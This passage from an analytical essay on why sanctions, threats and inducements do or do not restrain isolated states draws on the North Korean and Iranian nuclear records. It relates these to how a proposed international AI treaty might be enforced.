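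The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued in 2012 that Iran would behave cautiously with a nuclear weapon because its policy was made by "perfectly sane ayatollahs" who wanted to survive. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt had made a similar case about Saddam Hussein shortly before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Saddam used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds, who could not answer in kind. In the 1991 Gulf War he had such weapons but did not use them against American forces or Israel, both of which could have destroyed him. The example is persuasive because the same ruler behaved differently towards different enemies, although heavy bombing may also have made the weapons hard to use in 1991.

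The arithmetic shows why this view applies to some acts and not others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing power and life counts as a loss of 1,000. Then even a 5 per cent chance of that outcome is an expected loss of 50, which outweighs the expected gain of 49 from a 70 per cent chance of gaining 70. But a threat to overthrow a government over a stolen bank balance is not believable, so L for that kind of offence falls back to something like 15. Rulers who think this way should avoid the gravest acts and feel fairly free to commit lesser ones. Strategists call a version of this the stability–instability paradox, in which smaller provocations become safer when both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war.

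Fear for survival also increases the value of the bomb. Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes, Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, lost their regimes and their lives within a decade, which gives other authoritarian leaders a personal reason to keep theirs. So a threat to a ruler's life can discourage him from firing a nuclear weapon but also encourage him to build one. Once he has built it, an invasion becomes much more dangerous, so the threat loses credibility and L shrinks for everything he does next.

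*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014) provides statistical evidence on this motive. Earlier studies found little difference between democracies and dictatorships in their pursuit of nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks suspected this was because the studies treated all dictatorships alike. They separated "personalist" regimes, in which one person controls appointments, the security forces and policy, from those in which a party or a group of officers can restrain or remove the leader.

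A personalist ruler, they argue, has more to gain from the bomb. He is often afraid to build a capable army because it could overthrow him, whereas nuclear weapons protect him from foreign attack while leaving the work to scientists. He also has less to lose, because no one at home can stop the spending, he stays comfortable when national income falls, and he can blame the hardship on foreigners. According to an On Wisconsin interview about this research, such leaders "don't really internalize" the international costs the way others do.

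Way and Weeks test this in a 2012 draft covering 1946 to 2009. They measure personal rule mainly with eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces. Because researchers disagree about when some nuclear programmes began, they ran every analysis on two sets of dates. Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 per cent of their years on one set of dates and 7 per cent on the other, compared with 2.7 and 2.1 per cent for all other regimes. After adjusting for neighbours, military resources and income, they estimate that the odds of pursuit were about five or six times as high for personalist regimes as for others.

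Slow programmes might have inflated that result, because a disorganised dictatorship can spend thirty years failing to build a bomb, and each year would count as pursuit. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at the decision to start a programme, and found that personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely to do so in any given year. This estimate is much less certain because it is based on 17 starts in one data set and 15 in the other. The main result held when they removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

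North Korea counts as personalist, but Iran does not, even under Ayatollah Khomeini, though Way and Weeks acknowledge that many scholars would classify his rule that way. This affects how to read the condition, because A has to measure what matters to whoever makes the decision. Sanctions that ruin a country may take very little from a ruler who controls the treasury. Where several factions share power, as in Iran, the people who lose money are more likely to have some say in the decision.

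Way and Weeks, however, cite research by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright which found that sanctions are more likely to destabilise personalist dictators than party or military regimes, perhaps because such dictators need foreign income to pay their followers. Way and Weeks suspect that this result reflects a selection effect of the kind Miller describes, in which other dictators risk sanctions only when their position is strong. If the finding is sound, it suggests that money reaching the inner circle matters more than national trade.

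### Benefits that others can create

A third group of scholars starts from the fact that A depends largely on other governments. If a country has little to lose because others have cut it off, they can give it something to lose. Leon Sigal's *Disarming Strangers* (1998), a study of American diplomacy with North Korea, argued that Pyongyang was playing tit for tat, cooperating when Washington kept its promises and retaliating when Washington did not. In Sigal's account, offers had worked where pressure had failed.

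Etel Solingen argues that the same offer might work on one government and not another because their leaders rely on different coalitions to stay in power. Some leaders depend on exporters, investors and others who profit from foreign trade. A nuclear programme hurts these leaders because it frightens investors and invites sanctions. Others depend on the army, state industries and groups that fear foreign competition, so a weapons programme can be popular and sanctions bearable. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, report that decisions to give up nuclear weapons since the 1970s have correlated closely with decisions to join the world economy.

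Solingen and Malnight also warn against measuring this by trade figures. Park Chung-hee turned South Korea towards export-led growth in 1964, when the country still traded very little. The future his government was planning for mattered more than its current trade. So Iran's $1,200 of trade per head and North Korea's $120 are a poor guide to how much either government would value an offer. A poor, closed country whose leaders want to open it could have a good deal to lose. Solingen and Malnight think the fate of Iran's nuclear programme depends heavily on the balance between supporters and opponents of a more open economy.

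Solingen's argument is less hopeful than it first appears. Sigal's reading suggests that a reliable offer can move almost any government, but if Solingen is right, an offer works only with leaders who want what it contains. Foreign investment brings foreign managers, outside news and businesspeople with their own money. A ruler who stays in power by controlling all of these may see the offer as a threat, and a larger offer could then make matters worse. It is also unclear whether the offer or the willing leaders must come first, since a trade deal may strengthen the faction that favours openness, but that faction must already have enough influence to get the deal signed.

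In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that even a well-chosen offer requires the government to believe that it can escape punishment by behaving well, which he thinks policymakers often overlook. He argues that the United States has spent three decades weakening that belief. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons after 1991, yet severe sanctions remained and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, and eight years later Washington backed the air campaign that brought Gaddafi down. Miller counts American conduct towards North Korea in the 1990s and towards Iran in 2018 as further examples.

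The condition can include this. Let r be the probability that other governments punish a state which has complied. Complying is then worth A − r × (A + L), and the condition becomes

(p − r) × (A + L) > q × G

A penalty now deters only to the extent that cheating makes it more likely. If r is 0.1, the great power in the table, which was comfortably deterred before, cheats because the extra expected penalty from cheating falls to 40, less than the gain of 42. When r is as large as p, no threat will deter the government, however severe, because it expects the same treatment whether or not it cheats.

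Robert Litwak's *Outlier States* (2012) applies the same reasoning to threats of overthrow. It argues that isolated governments can be deterred, but that the United States has often left unclear whether it wants them to change their conduct or wants them gone. A ruler who expects an attempt on his life whatever he does has no reason to restrain himself. People who believe in deterrence by fear and people who believe in offers therefore agree in practice that Washington has to be able to leave a hostile regime alone.

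Coe argues that inducements mirror sanctions and should work under similar conditions. In his account, they failed with France and Pakistan because both expected American favours whether or not they stopped pursuing nuclear weapons. Miller replies that he never claimed inducements were generally weaker, and grants that they mattered with Iran and that a formal alliance might have persuaded Pakistan. Together, their accounts imply that inducements work only if relief arrives when the government complies and stops when it cheats, and the government is convinced that both will happen.

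### How much the statistics can settle

Nuclear programmes are rare, and there are more theories about them than cases. In *Examining explanations for nuclear proliferation*, Bell (2016) checked the variables that earlier statistical studies had proposed. He tried each one in many combinations with the others, tested whether a model built on some cases could predict the rest, and used a machine-learning method that searches for complicated patterns. According to Solingen and Malnight's reply to him, no variable consistently explained or predicted which states sought nuclear weapons.

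They agree with much of this but also blame poor measurement. Trade openness, for example, is a poor proxy for the coalitions in Solingen's theory. They also repeat Bell's own caution that a weak correlation does not prove a factor irrelevant. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the coalition theory harder to refute with statistics and more dependent on historians' judgements about which faction was in charge. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow adds that the causes of proliferation have changed over time. Patterns from the 1960s may therefore mislead anyone assessing a government today, especially one dealing with a different technology.

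North Korea fits the general theories badly. Miller and Vipin Narang have treated its success as an outlier that calls for changes to them. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) disputes this and suggests that the decisive factor was whether threatened neighbours were willing to use force. It contrasts North Korea with Iraq, Syria and Iran. Israel bombed nuclear sites in all three, but no one has bombed North Korea's. If that is the main difference, a lower q stopped the others, and what their leaders feared or wanted matters less than any of the three views suggests.

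### What would tell the views apart

The three views predict different patterns of behaviour over time.

| View | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing left to lose | The government goes as far as its money and technology allow, whatever others threaten or offer | A costly pause at a time when it could have gone ahead |
| Rulers fear for power and life | It avoids acts likely to bring invasion or overthrow, takes risks below that level, and responds little to offers of trade | An attack that plainly invited the regime's destruction, or restraint that ended when trade relief did |
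| Others can create something to lose | Programmes slow when relief arrives and speed up when it goes | Secret cheating while relief was arriving as promised, or no change after it began |

The most informative episodes are ones where one factor changed and the others stayed roughly the same. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 comes close, since the United States took away the benefits while Iran was still complying. If Iran's conduct changed soon afterwards, that would suggest the benefits had mattered. A single threat followed by restraint is much weaker evidence, because the government may never have intended to act.

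Even good episodes can be read in more than one way. A programme may pause because the engineers are stuck. A government can freeze the part that inspectors can see and continue elsewhere, in which case its apparent compliance is a sign of low p. Offers and threats usually come together, often in the same negotiation, and the government has good reason to deny that threats influenced it. Hacking provides many more events to study than nuclear diplomacy, but it is harder to be sure who was responsible.

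Each view may also be right about a different kind of act. A ruler could be afraid to launch a missile, open to a bargain over enrichment and indifferent to penalties for theft. The effect of an AI agreement would then depend largely on how he classified the act it forbids. Building a large data centre for a banned training run would take months or years, and the MIRI draft would make it grounds for air strikes, so fear for the regime might deter him somewhat. Copying a foreign company's model is quicker and harder to detect, and the North Korean government already endures penalties for other thefts.

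## North Korea's nuclear programme under penalties and offers

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for building nuclear power stations there. New members have eighteen months to accept safeguards, but according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the North Korean agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992. By the time North Korea admitted inspectors, the Soviet Union had collapsed without delivering the power stations, and its subsidised exports to North Korea had mostly stopped. The United States had also made concessions, withdrawing its nuclear weapons from South Korea and cancelling its main military exercise there for 1992.

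In May 1992 North Korea declared a nearly complete reprocessing plant and a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated in 1990, according to an IAEA briefing to the Security Council. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. The plutonium and the leftover waste should match because both come from the same fuel, but the inspectors' samples did not. This suggested to the IAEA that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. Some plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and the proportions in the samples pointed to several rounds of separation instead of one. American intelligence agencies later thought the missing plutonium might be enough for one or two bombs.

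The inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, calling them military buildings, and on 12 March 1993 it gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal. According to a United Nations account, the Security Council passed a resolution in May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution asked North Korea to reconsider and imposed no penalty. North Korea and the United States opened talks in early June, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, Pyongyang suspended the withdrawal. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear information service, Western lawyers considered North Korea still a member of the treaty, while Pyongyang maintained that it had left and was only delaying the effect.

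North Korea's threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty did it little harm and won it direct talks with Washington, which it had long wanted. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, which a government indifferent to benefits would have had no reason to do.

In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its one working reactor, at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions and drew up plans to bomb the site. North Korea, whose artillery could reach Seoul, replied that it would treat sanctions as an act of war. In June the former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and returned with an offer from Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, to freeze the programme. Threats alone had not stopped Kim from unloading the reactor. Threats and inducements then arrived together,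 so nobody can say which persuaded him to offer the freeze.

### The Agreed Framework

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. According to KEDO, the consortium created to carry it out, North Korea had to freeze a working 5-megawatt reactor, an unfinished reprocessing plant and a half-built 50-megawatt reactor, all at Yongbyon, and a half-built 200-megawatt reactor at Taechon. The small reactor could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The two larger ones together would have had fifty times its electrical capacity, so most of the plutonium the freeze prevented would have come from them.

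According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, North Korea would first stop its nuclear work, later let the IAEA account for all its nuclear material, and only then dismantle its reactors. This order postponed the accounting, which was the issue that had caused the crisis. In return, the United States would arrange two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, a type less useful for making bombs, and supply fuel oil until the first was ready. NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, lists the deadlines and the other American commitments.

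| American commitment | What North Korea received |
|---|---|
| Two light-water reactors by 2003 | Neither. Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, and the consortium stopped work in 2003 |
| 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year | Most of it, often late because Congress was slow to pay, until November 2002 |
| Lower barriers to trade and investment | Partial easing in 2000, with most sanctions still in place |
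| Formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons | General statements of peaceful intent; in 2002 a leaked Pentagon review listed North Korea among possible nuclear targets |

North Korea kept the reactors shut for eight years while inspectors lived on site, although it had a working reactor and fuel rods ready to reprocess. It did so during a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people, when it had as little to lose as at any time in its history. This is the clearest evidence that such governments do not simply go as far as their technology allows.

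However, North Korea was also pursuing another route to the bomb. In the late 1990s it bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Pervez Musharraf, who became Pakistan's president in 2001, later wrote that Khan had sent nearly two dozen. An enrichment hall is much easier to hide than a reactor. The Agreed Framework mostly concerned plutonium, but it also committed North Korea to a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment.

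North Korea's secret cheating during a period of relief counts against the view that benefits secure good behaviour, but the evidence is weaker because the relief came late. Kim Jong Il, who succeeded his father in 1994, may have bought the centrifuges in case the United States failed to keep its commitments, or he may have wanted them regardless. The purchases are consistent with either motive.

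### Leaving with one day's notice

In October 2002, American diplomats confronted Pyongyang with intelligence about uranium enrichment. They reported that North Korean officials had admitted to it, which North Korea denied. The consortium stopped its oil shipments in November. In December, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The treaty's members have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea then extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 fuel rods, which had stayed in the country.

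Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon a year later, and the site's director let him hold some of the new plutonium in a sealed glass jar. In *Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin call the end of the Agreed Framework the first of several moments when an American decision made the danger worse. Washington had responded to an enrichment programme still years from producing a bomb by giving up its controls on plutonium that could be used in one within months. A sympathetic review in Responsible Statecraft (2023) compares this with the American debate over the Iran deal, in which critics who feared a distant danger removed the barriers to a present one.

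### Twenty-five million dollars

Talks resumed with China, Japan, Russia and South Korea also taking part. Light-water reactors (LWRs) were again the sticking point. Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan told Hecker "No LWR, no deal", and the American official Robert Joseph answered "No LWR till pigs fly". On 19 September 2005 the six governments nonetheless issued a joint statement in which North Korea undertook to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes. The United States then issued its own statement, which, according to Hecker and Serbin, withdrew key provisions.

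Four days before the joint statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. The Macau authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere dropped North Korean customers to protect their own access to dollars. Pyongyang refused to continue negotiating until it got the money back. It launched a long-range missile in July 2006 and carried out its first nuclear test in October, after which the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on the country. In 2007 Washington arranged the money's return, and North Korea shut down its reactor within weeks.

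The frozen sum was less than one per cent of a year's recorded trade, yet the dispute over it held up the talks for more than a year. North Korea's leaders clearly still had something to lose, perhaps because the freeze threatened the banking channels they used to pay for their own circle's needs. But instead of complying, they walked out of the talks and tested a bomb. The freeze became useful to Washington only when it could offer to return the money.

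Under a February 2007 accord, North Korea began disabling Yongbyon in stages. Hecker inspected the work in 2007 and 2008 and judged it serious but reversible in less than a year. During the same period, the outside world discovered that North Korea had helped Syria build a secret reactor for making plutonium. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in September 2007, but the governments involved kept quiet for months, and North Korea faced almost no consequences. Helping another country towards the bomb is among the acts most likely to provoke an attack, so a ruler governed by fear for his survival should have avoided it. Kim Jong Il seems to have judged, correctly, that the risk would fall on Syria.

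The accord collapsed in late 2008 in a dispute over verification. Hecker and Serbin blame both American hardliners and Kim's stroke that August, and they concede that Pyongyang had put weapons ahead of diplomacy before Barack Obama took office. In their reading, North Korea attempted a satellite launch in April 2009 to provoke UN condemnation, which it then used as an excuse to expel inspectors and hold a second nuclear test in May. In 2010 it showed Hecker a modern centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. The hall was too advanced to have been developed in a year or two, so the American accusation of 2002 had been at least partly right.

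On 29 February 2012, Kim Jong Un's new government agreed to stop enrichment at Yongbyon, suspend nuclear and long-range missile tests and readmit observers. The United States would send roughly 200,000 tons of food. Within weeks North Korea announced a satellite launch, which it claimed the deal allowed, and Obama abandoned the agreement. Hecker and Serbin think the technical gain from one rocket was tiny compared with the value of having observers at Yongbyon, where North Korea doubled the size of the centrifuge hall over the next couple of years.

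### Sanctions on ordinary trade

Before 2016, UN sanctions mostly covered weapons, luxury goods and named companies. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test, in January 2016, the Security Council started restricting ordinary trade. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its oil imports. China voted for these measures and, for a time, largely enforced them.

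According to KOTRA, North Korea's exports fell under sanctions from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $1.77 billion in 2017 and $240 million in 2018, a drop of more than 90 per cent in two years. Imports fell by less than a third. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018. These figures miss smuggling, including oil that tankers transferred at sea, so the true loss was probably smaller.

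The weapons programme sped up as the sanctions tightened. Hecker and Serbin estimate that the test of 3 September 2017 had a yield of 200 to 250 kilotons, about fifteen times that of the Hiroshima bomb and consistent with a hydrogen bomb. In November North Korea launched a missile that could probably reach any part of the United States. Kim Jong Un then declared his nuclear force complete and turned to diplomacy. He may have wanted relief from the sanctions, or he may have waited until he could negotiate from strength, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

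The Hanoi summit of February 2019 is better evidence. Kim and Donald Trump had met in Singapore the previous June and promised in general terms to work towards denuclearisation. In Hanoi, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States lifted the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. The sanctions evidently hurt enough for him to give up part of his production to end them, but he did not offer his finished weapons. Trump wanted more and left. Hecker and Serbin say that his adviser John Bolton had persuaded him to walk away from anything less than total capitulation. Defenders of the decision answer that the trade would have used up most of America's leverage and left North Korea with its warheads and its other enrichment sites.

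North Korea's last known nuclear test was in September 2017, but production has continued. Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 it had assembled around 60 warheads and had material for at least 90. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) notes that the comparable estimate a year earlier was 50 warheads. In August 2026 Trump put the number at 57. South Korea's defence minister replied that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, then explained that he had taken it from a private institute, according to Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that a South Korean minister said in 2025 that four enrichment plants were running every day.

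Kim now says he will talk if Washington drops its "hostile policy" and respects North Korea's nuclear status. On 4 December 2026, three days after Kim met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Trump hinted at a meeting with Kim, but The Korea Herald's *Trump again floats Kim meeting* (2026) reports that the two have not met since 2019. Analysts in The Korea Times' *Ball in N. Korea's court after Trump's summit overture, experts say* (2026) think support from Russia and China has reduced Kim's need for sanctions relief.

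### Was the programme ever for sale?

Hecker and Serbin argue that all three Kims followed a dual-track strategy, pursuing both diplomacy and nuclear weapons because either accommodation with the United States or a bomb could protect the regime if the other failed. They reject the common American account in which North Korea cheated on one good-faith deal after another. Washington kept demanding that North Korea choose between the two, and abandoned imperfect deals without asking whether the alternative was worse. Hecker and Serbin would have treated each violation as a technical risk to weigh against the limits the deal still provided.

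The opposing view is that Pyongyang never intended to give up the programme and negotiated to gain time and aid. Considerable evidence supports this. North Korea started its nuclear work with Soviet help at the end of the 1950s, and it hid plutonium before the United States had made it any promises. It bought centrifuges while it was receiving the fuel oil, and built a reactor in Syria during the six-party talks. No agreement ever removed plutonium from the country. Hecker and Serbin themselves interpret several rounds of diplomacy, such as the one before the 2006 test, as mostly attempts to gain time.

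The two accounts differ less than they first appear to, because Hecker and Serbin accept that each Kim meant to keep the weapons until he had a settlement with Washington that satisfied him. North Korea would therefore have given up finished bombs, if at all, only for a lasting peace it could trust, and no American president can bind the next. It asked for much less in return for halting new production. It did so for fuel oil in 1994 and for oil and the return of frozen money in 2007, and in 2012 it agreed to halt enrichment at Yongbyon for food. The record supports Hecker and Serbin about production and the sceptics about the stockpile.

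Both accounts have a weakness that more historical evidence will not resolve. Hecker and Serbin assume that North Korea would have kept to the deals Washington abandoned, but it could have gone on enriching uranium at sites nobody was inspecting. The sceptics can describe any pause, however long, as buying time, but North Korea went eight years without producing plutonium, which is a long time to stall for a government that already had the fuel rods.

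### Bomb, pause and peace

Outside governments threatened North Korea with sanctions and air strikes and also made it offers, but it still developed nuclear weapons. Its rulers probably wanted them more because they feared for the regime.

Penalties and offers paused North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 to early 2003. Part of the benefit was permanent, because two large unfinished reactors deteriorated during the freeze and North Korea never completed them. With them, it could by now have had hundreds of bombs. The pause began under threat and lasted while benefits were arriving, and production restarted within months after they stopped. Apart from the hidden enrichment, this roughly fits the view that other countries can give an isolated state something to lose.

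There has been no large-scale war on the peninsula since 1953. An invasion of the South would have brought in the United States and probably ended the regime, and the North has avoided one under three rulers, with and without nuclear weapons. Short of invasion, it has taken large risks. Its agents blew up a South Korean airliner in 1987, killing 115 people, and an international investigation found that one of its submarines sank a South Korean warship in 2010, killing 46, which Pyongyang denies. This pattern fits rulers who fear for their lives better than rulers who are reckless, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody knows how often a Kim wanted to invade and decided against it. Fear of war also restrains the North's adversaries, none of whom has bombed Yongbyon.

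### Exit and late penalties

A notice period helps only if other governments use it. In 1993 they had the full three months and responded with a resolution that carried no penalty. In 2003 they had one day, but even after the IAEA reported the matter to the Security Council that February, the Council imposed no sanctions until after the missile launches and nuclear test of 2006. The short notice mattered less than the fuel rods and processing plant that North Korea had when it left. If the Agreed Framework had sent the rods abroad at the start, restarting would have taken years instead of months.

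The MIRI draft treaty applies this lesson to AI by requiring a member to surrender its large computing clusters before it leaves. Inspectors can count chips, as they could have counted fuel rods, but they cannot confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a model, so a state that has obtained one can keep it after leaving.

Penalties that arrive after the weapon face a harder task than threats made before it. The gain, G, is by then certain, and the only thing left to offer is relief from the penalties. If that relief is worth R, and the government gives a probability t to its arriving and lasting, disarming pays only when

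t × R > G

In the earlier table's invented numbers, the weapon was worth 70 and the great power's entire benefit from good relations was worth 60. Relief on that scale would not persuade even a government that fully believed the relief would come to give up the weapon. But the sixtieth warhead is worth much less to Kim than the first, so the same relief might persuade him to halt production, which is close to what he offered in Hanoi. He would probably demand more now, because each ton of coal that China buys despite the sanctions makes lifting them less valuable to him.

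## Iran's nuclear programme under agreement and attack

North Korea had already built its first weapons when the heaviest penalties arrived. Iran has no known weapon, so other governments have spent more than twenty years trying to influence its decision on whether to build one, which Tehran does not seem to have made. They gave Iran substantial benefits and then withdrew them, sabotaged its machines, and bombed its plants in two separate years. For most of that time, IAEA inspectors measured what happened next. Iran therefore offers the best before-and-after comparison of any isolated state, though a rough one, because several things usually changed at once.

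### The halt of 2003

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Fourteen months later Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), from December 2003 to February 2006 Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to sites a country has not declared. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped working on nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2003 because of international pressure. Iran denies that it ever had a weapons programme.

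Iran's halt in 2003 has several possible explanations. Fear is the obvious one, since American troops had taken Baghdad that April, but the invasion also removed Saddam Hussein, who was probably Iran's main reason for wanting a bomb. Inspectors had also started to uncover the secret work, and the Europeans were offering trade talks and keeping the matter away from the Security Council. Iran began to restart in 2005, and any of three changes could explain why. The hardliner Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had won the presidency, the Europeans had made an offer that Tehran found insulting, and the war in Iraq had tied down the American army.

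### Stuxnet and the oil sanctions

A centrifuge spins uranium gas fast enough to separate the heavier atoms from the lighter ones used in bombs. In 2009 and early 2010, the Stuxnet worm made the centrifuge motors at Iran's Natanz plant run too fast and then too slow, while operators saw normal readings on their screens. It probably broke about 1,000 of nearly 9,000 machines. The IAEA counted about 4,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in mid-2009, under 3,800 in January 2010, and about 4,800 by that November.

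Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing despite Stuxnet. It rose from roughly 1,800 kilograms to 3,200 in the year after November 2009, because Iran got more out of the centrifuges that still worked. In February 2010, when the damage was at about its worst, Iran began enriching to 20 per cent for the first time. Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused run from almost nothing to two years. The low estimates leave out the months that engineers spent hunting for faults, and the high ones may include breakdowns that these unreliable centrifuges would have suffered anyway.

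Between 2010 and 2012 the UN, the United States and the European Union extended their sanctions from nuclear suppliers to Iran's whole economy. Washington threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. Oil exports fell by about half, and the economy shrank by around 7 per cent in 2012. While Congress was considering the bank measure, Barry Blechman, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, predicted that it would break up the coalition against Iran and barely affect the people who decided nuclear policy.

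The coalition held. For a while the second prediction looked right, because Iran more than doubled its installed centrifuges, to about 19,000 by late 2013. Then, in November 2013, it agreed to stop enriching to 20 per cent and to freeze most of the rest of its programme in return for partial sanctions relief. Iranian voters had elected Hassan Rouhani that June on a promise to end the sanctions, which is roughly how pressure should work under Solingen's theory of coalitions. But secret talks had begun before the election in Oman, where Washington had dropped its old demand that Iran give up enrichment entirely. Sanctions probably made Iran want a deal, but it might not have signed one without the American concession.

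### What the 2015 deal limited

About 7 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent, the level for power stations, means removing about 809 of the other atoms. Reaching 60 per cent means removing 988, and reaching weapons grade, at around 90 per cent, means removing 992. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium has therefore already been done in a stock of power-station fuel.

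Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years. For fifteen years it could not enrich beyond 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas. That much gas contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. To make a bomb, Iran would therefore have had to start mostly from natural uranium, with about a quarter of its former centrifuges. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. To comply, Iran shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, dismantled about 13,000 centrifuges and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete.

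The IAEA confirmed these steps in January 2016, and the sanctions were lifted. In its quarterly reports, the agency then found Iran within the limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium. Iran twice slightly exceeded a separate limit on heavy water in 2016 and sent the excess abroad. When Trump left the deal in May 2018, Iran held 124 kilograms of enriched uranium, against a limit equivalent to 203 kilograms, excluding the fluorine in the gas.

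This is good evidence that a state under heavy sanctions can keep an agreement, but it does not show why. In the condition for complying, the deal raised A through trade, p through inspection and L through the snapback, and lowered q by removing machines.

Critics objected that the limits would expire and that Iran had never accounted for its past. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) point out in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the IAEA paused its long investigation of covert work while the deal was in effect. Inspectors reopened it in 2019 and found uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran never satisfactorily explained. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic* (2025) accepts that this was a clear violation of safeguards, but reports that the agency found no evidence of a current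 illicit programme. Iran seems to have kept to the limits on its present activity while concealing its earlier work.

### After the benefits went

| IAEA figure | Total enriched uranium (kg) | Of which at up to 60% (kg) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 124 | 0 | The United States leaves the deal while Iran is complying |
| November 2020 | 2,443 | 0 | Eighteen months into Iran's stepwise breaches |
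| May 2021 | 3,241 | 2 | A month after sabotage at Natanz; talks on reviving the deal |
| November 2023 | 4,487 | 128 | Shortly after an informal understanding with Washington |
| November 2024 | 6,604 | 182 | The IAEA board censures Iran |
| June 2025 | 9,875 | 441 | The eve of the Israeli attack |

Iran stayed within the limits for a year after the American withdrawal, while European governments tried, mostly without success, to keep trade going. In early May 2019 Washington ended the exemptions that had let China, India and others go on buying Iranian oil, and within a week Tehran announced that it would abandon the limits step by step. That July it exceeded the caps on its enriched uranium stockpile and enrichment level. Iran changed course when its oil income was running out, rather than when the United States left the deal a year earlier, and this timing is the clearest sign in the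 Iranian record that the deal's benefits had been restraining the programme.

Sabotage makes the later figures harder to interpret. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, and in November a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western agencies regarded as the head of the weapons work before 2003. Iran's parliament responded within days by passing a law ordering enrichment to 20 per cent and cuts to inspection, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. On 11 April another explosion cut the power at Natanz. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, a level no other state without nuclear weapons has stockpiled. Iran had already started talks on reviving the deal, so it may have used the sabotage partly as a pretext to strengthen its bargaining position.

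Diplomatic censure had similar results. In June 2022, days after a critical resolution by the IAEA's board, Iran removed the agency's cameras. The IAEA (2025) judges that it cannot restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran has made since then. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran announced a fourfold increase in its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 per cent after another resolution in November 2024. In about seven months it added 259 kilograms to its stockpile, compared with 182 in the previous three and a half years.

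The one lull in the growth of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent came in 2023, when Washington and Tehran reached an informal understanding that included a prisoner exchange and the release of $6 billion in frozen money. The stock was about 121 kilograms in both August 2023 and February 2024, partly because Iran diluted some of it. By February, Washington had blocked the money again, after Hamas attacked Israel in October. A single lull is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what happened in 2013 and 2019.

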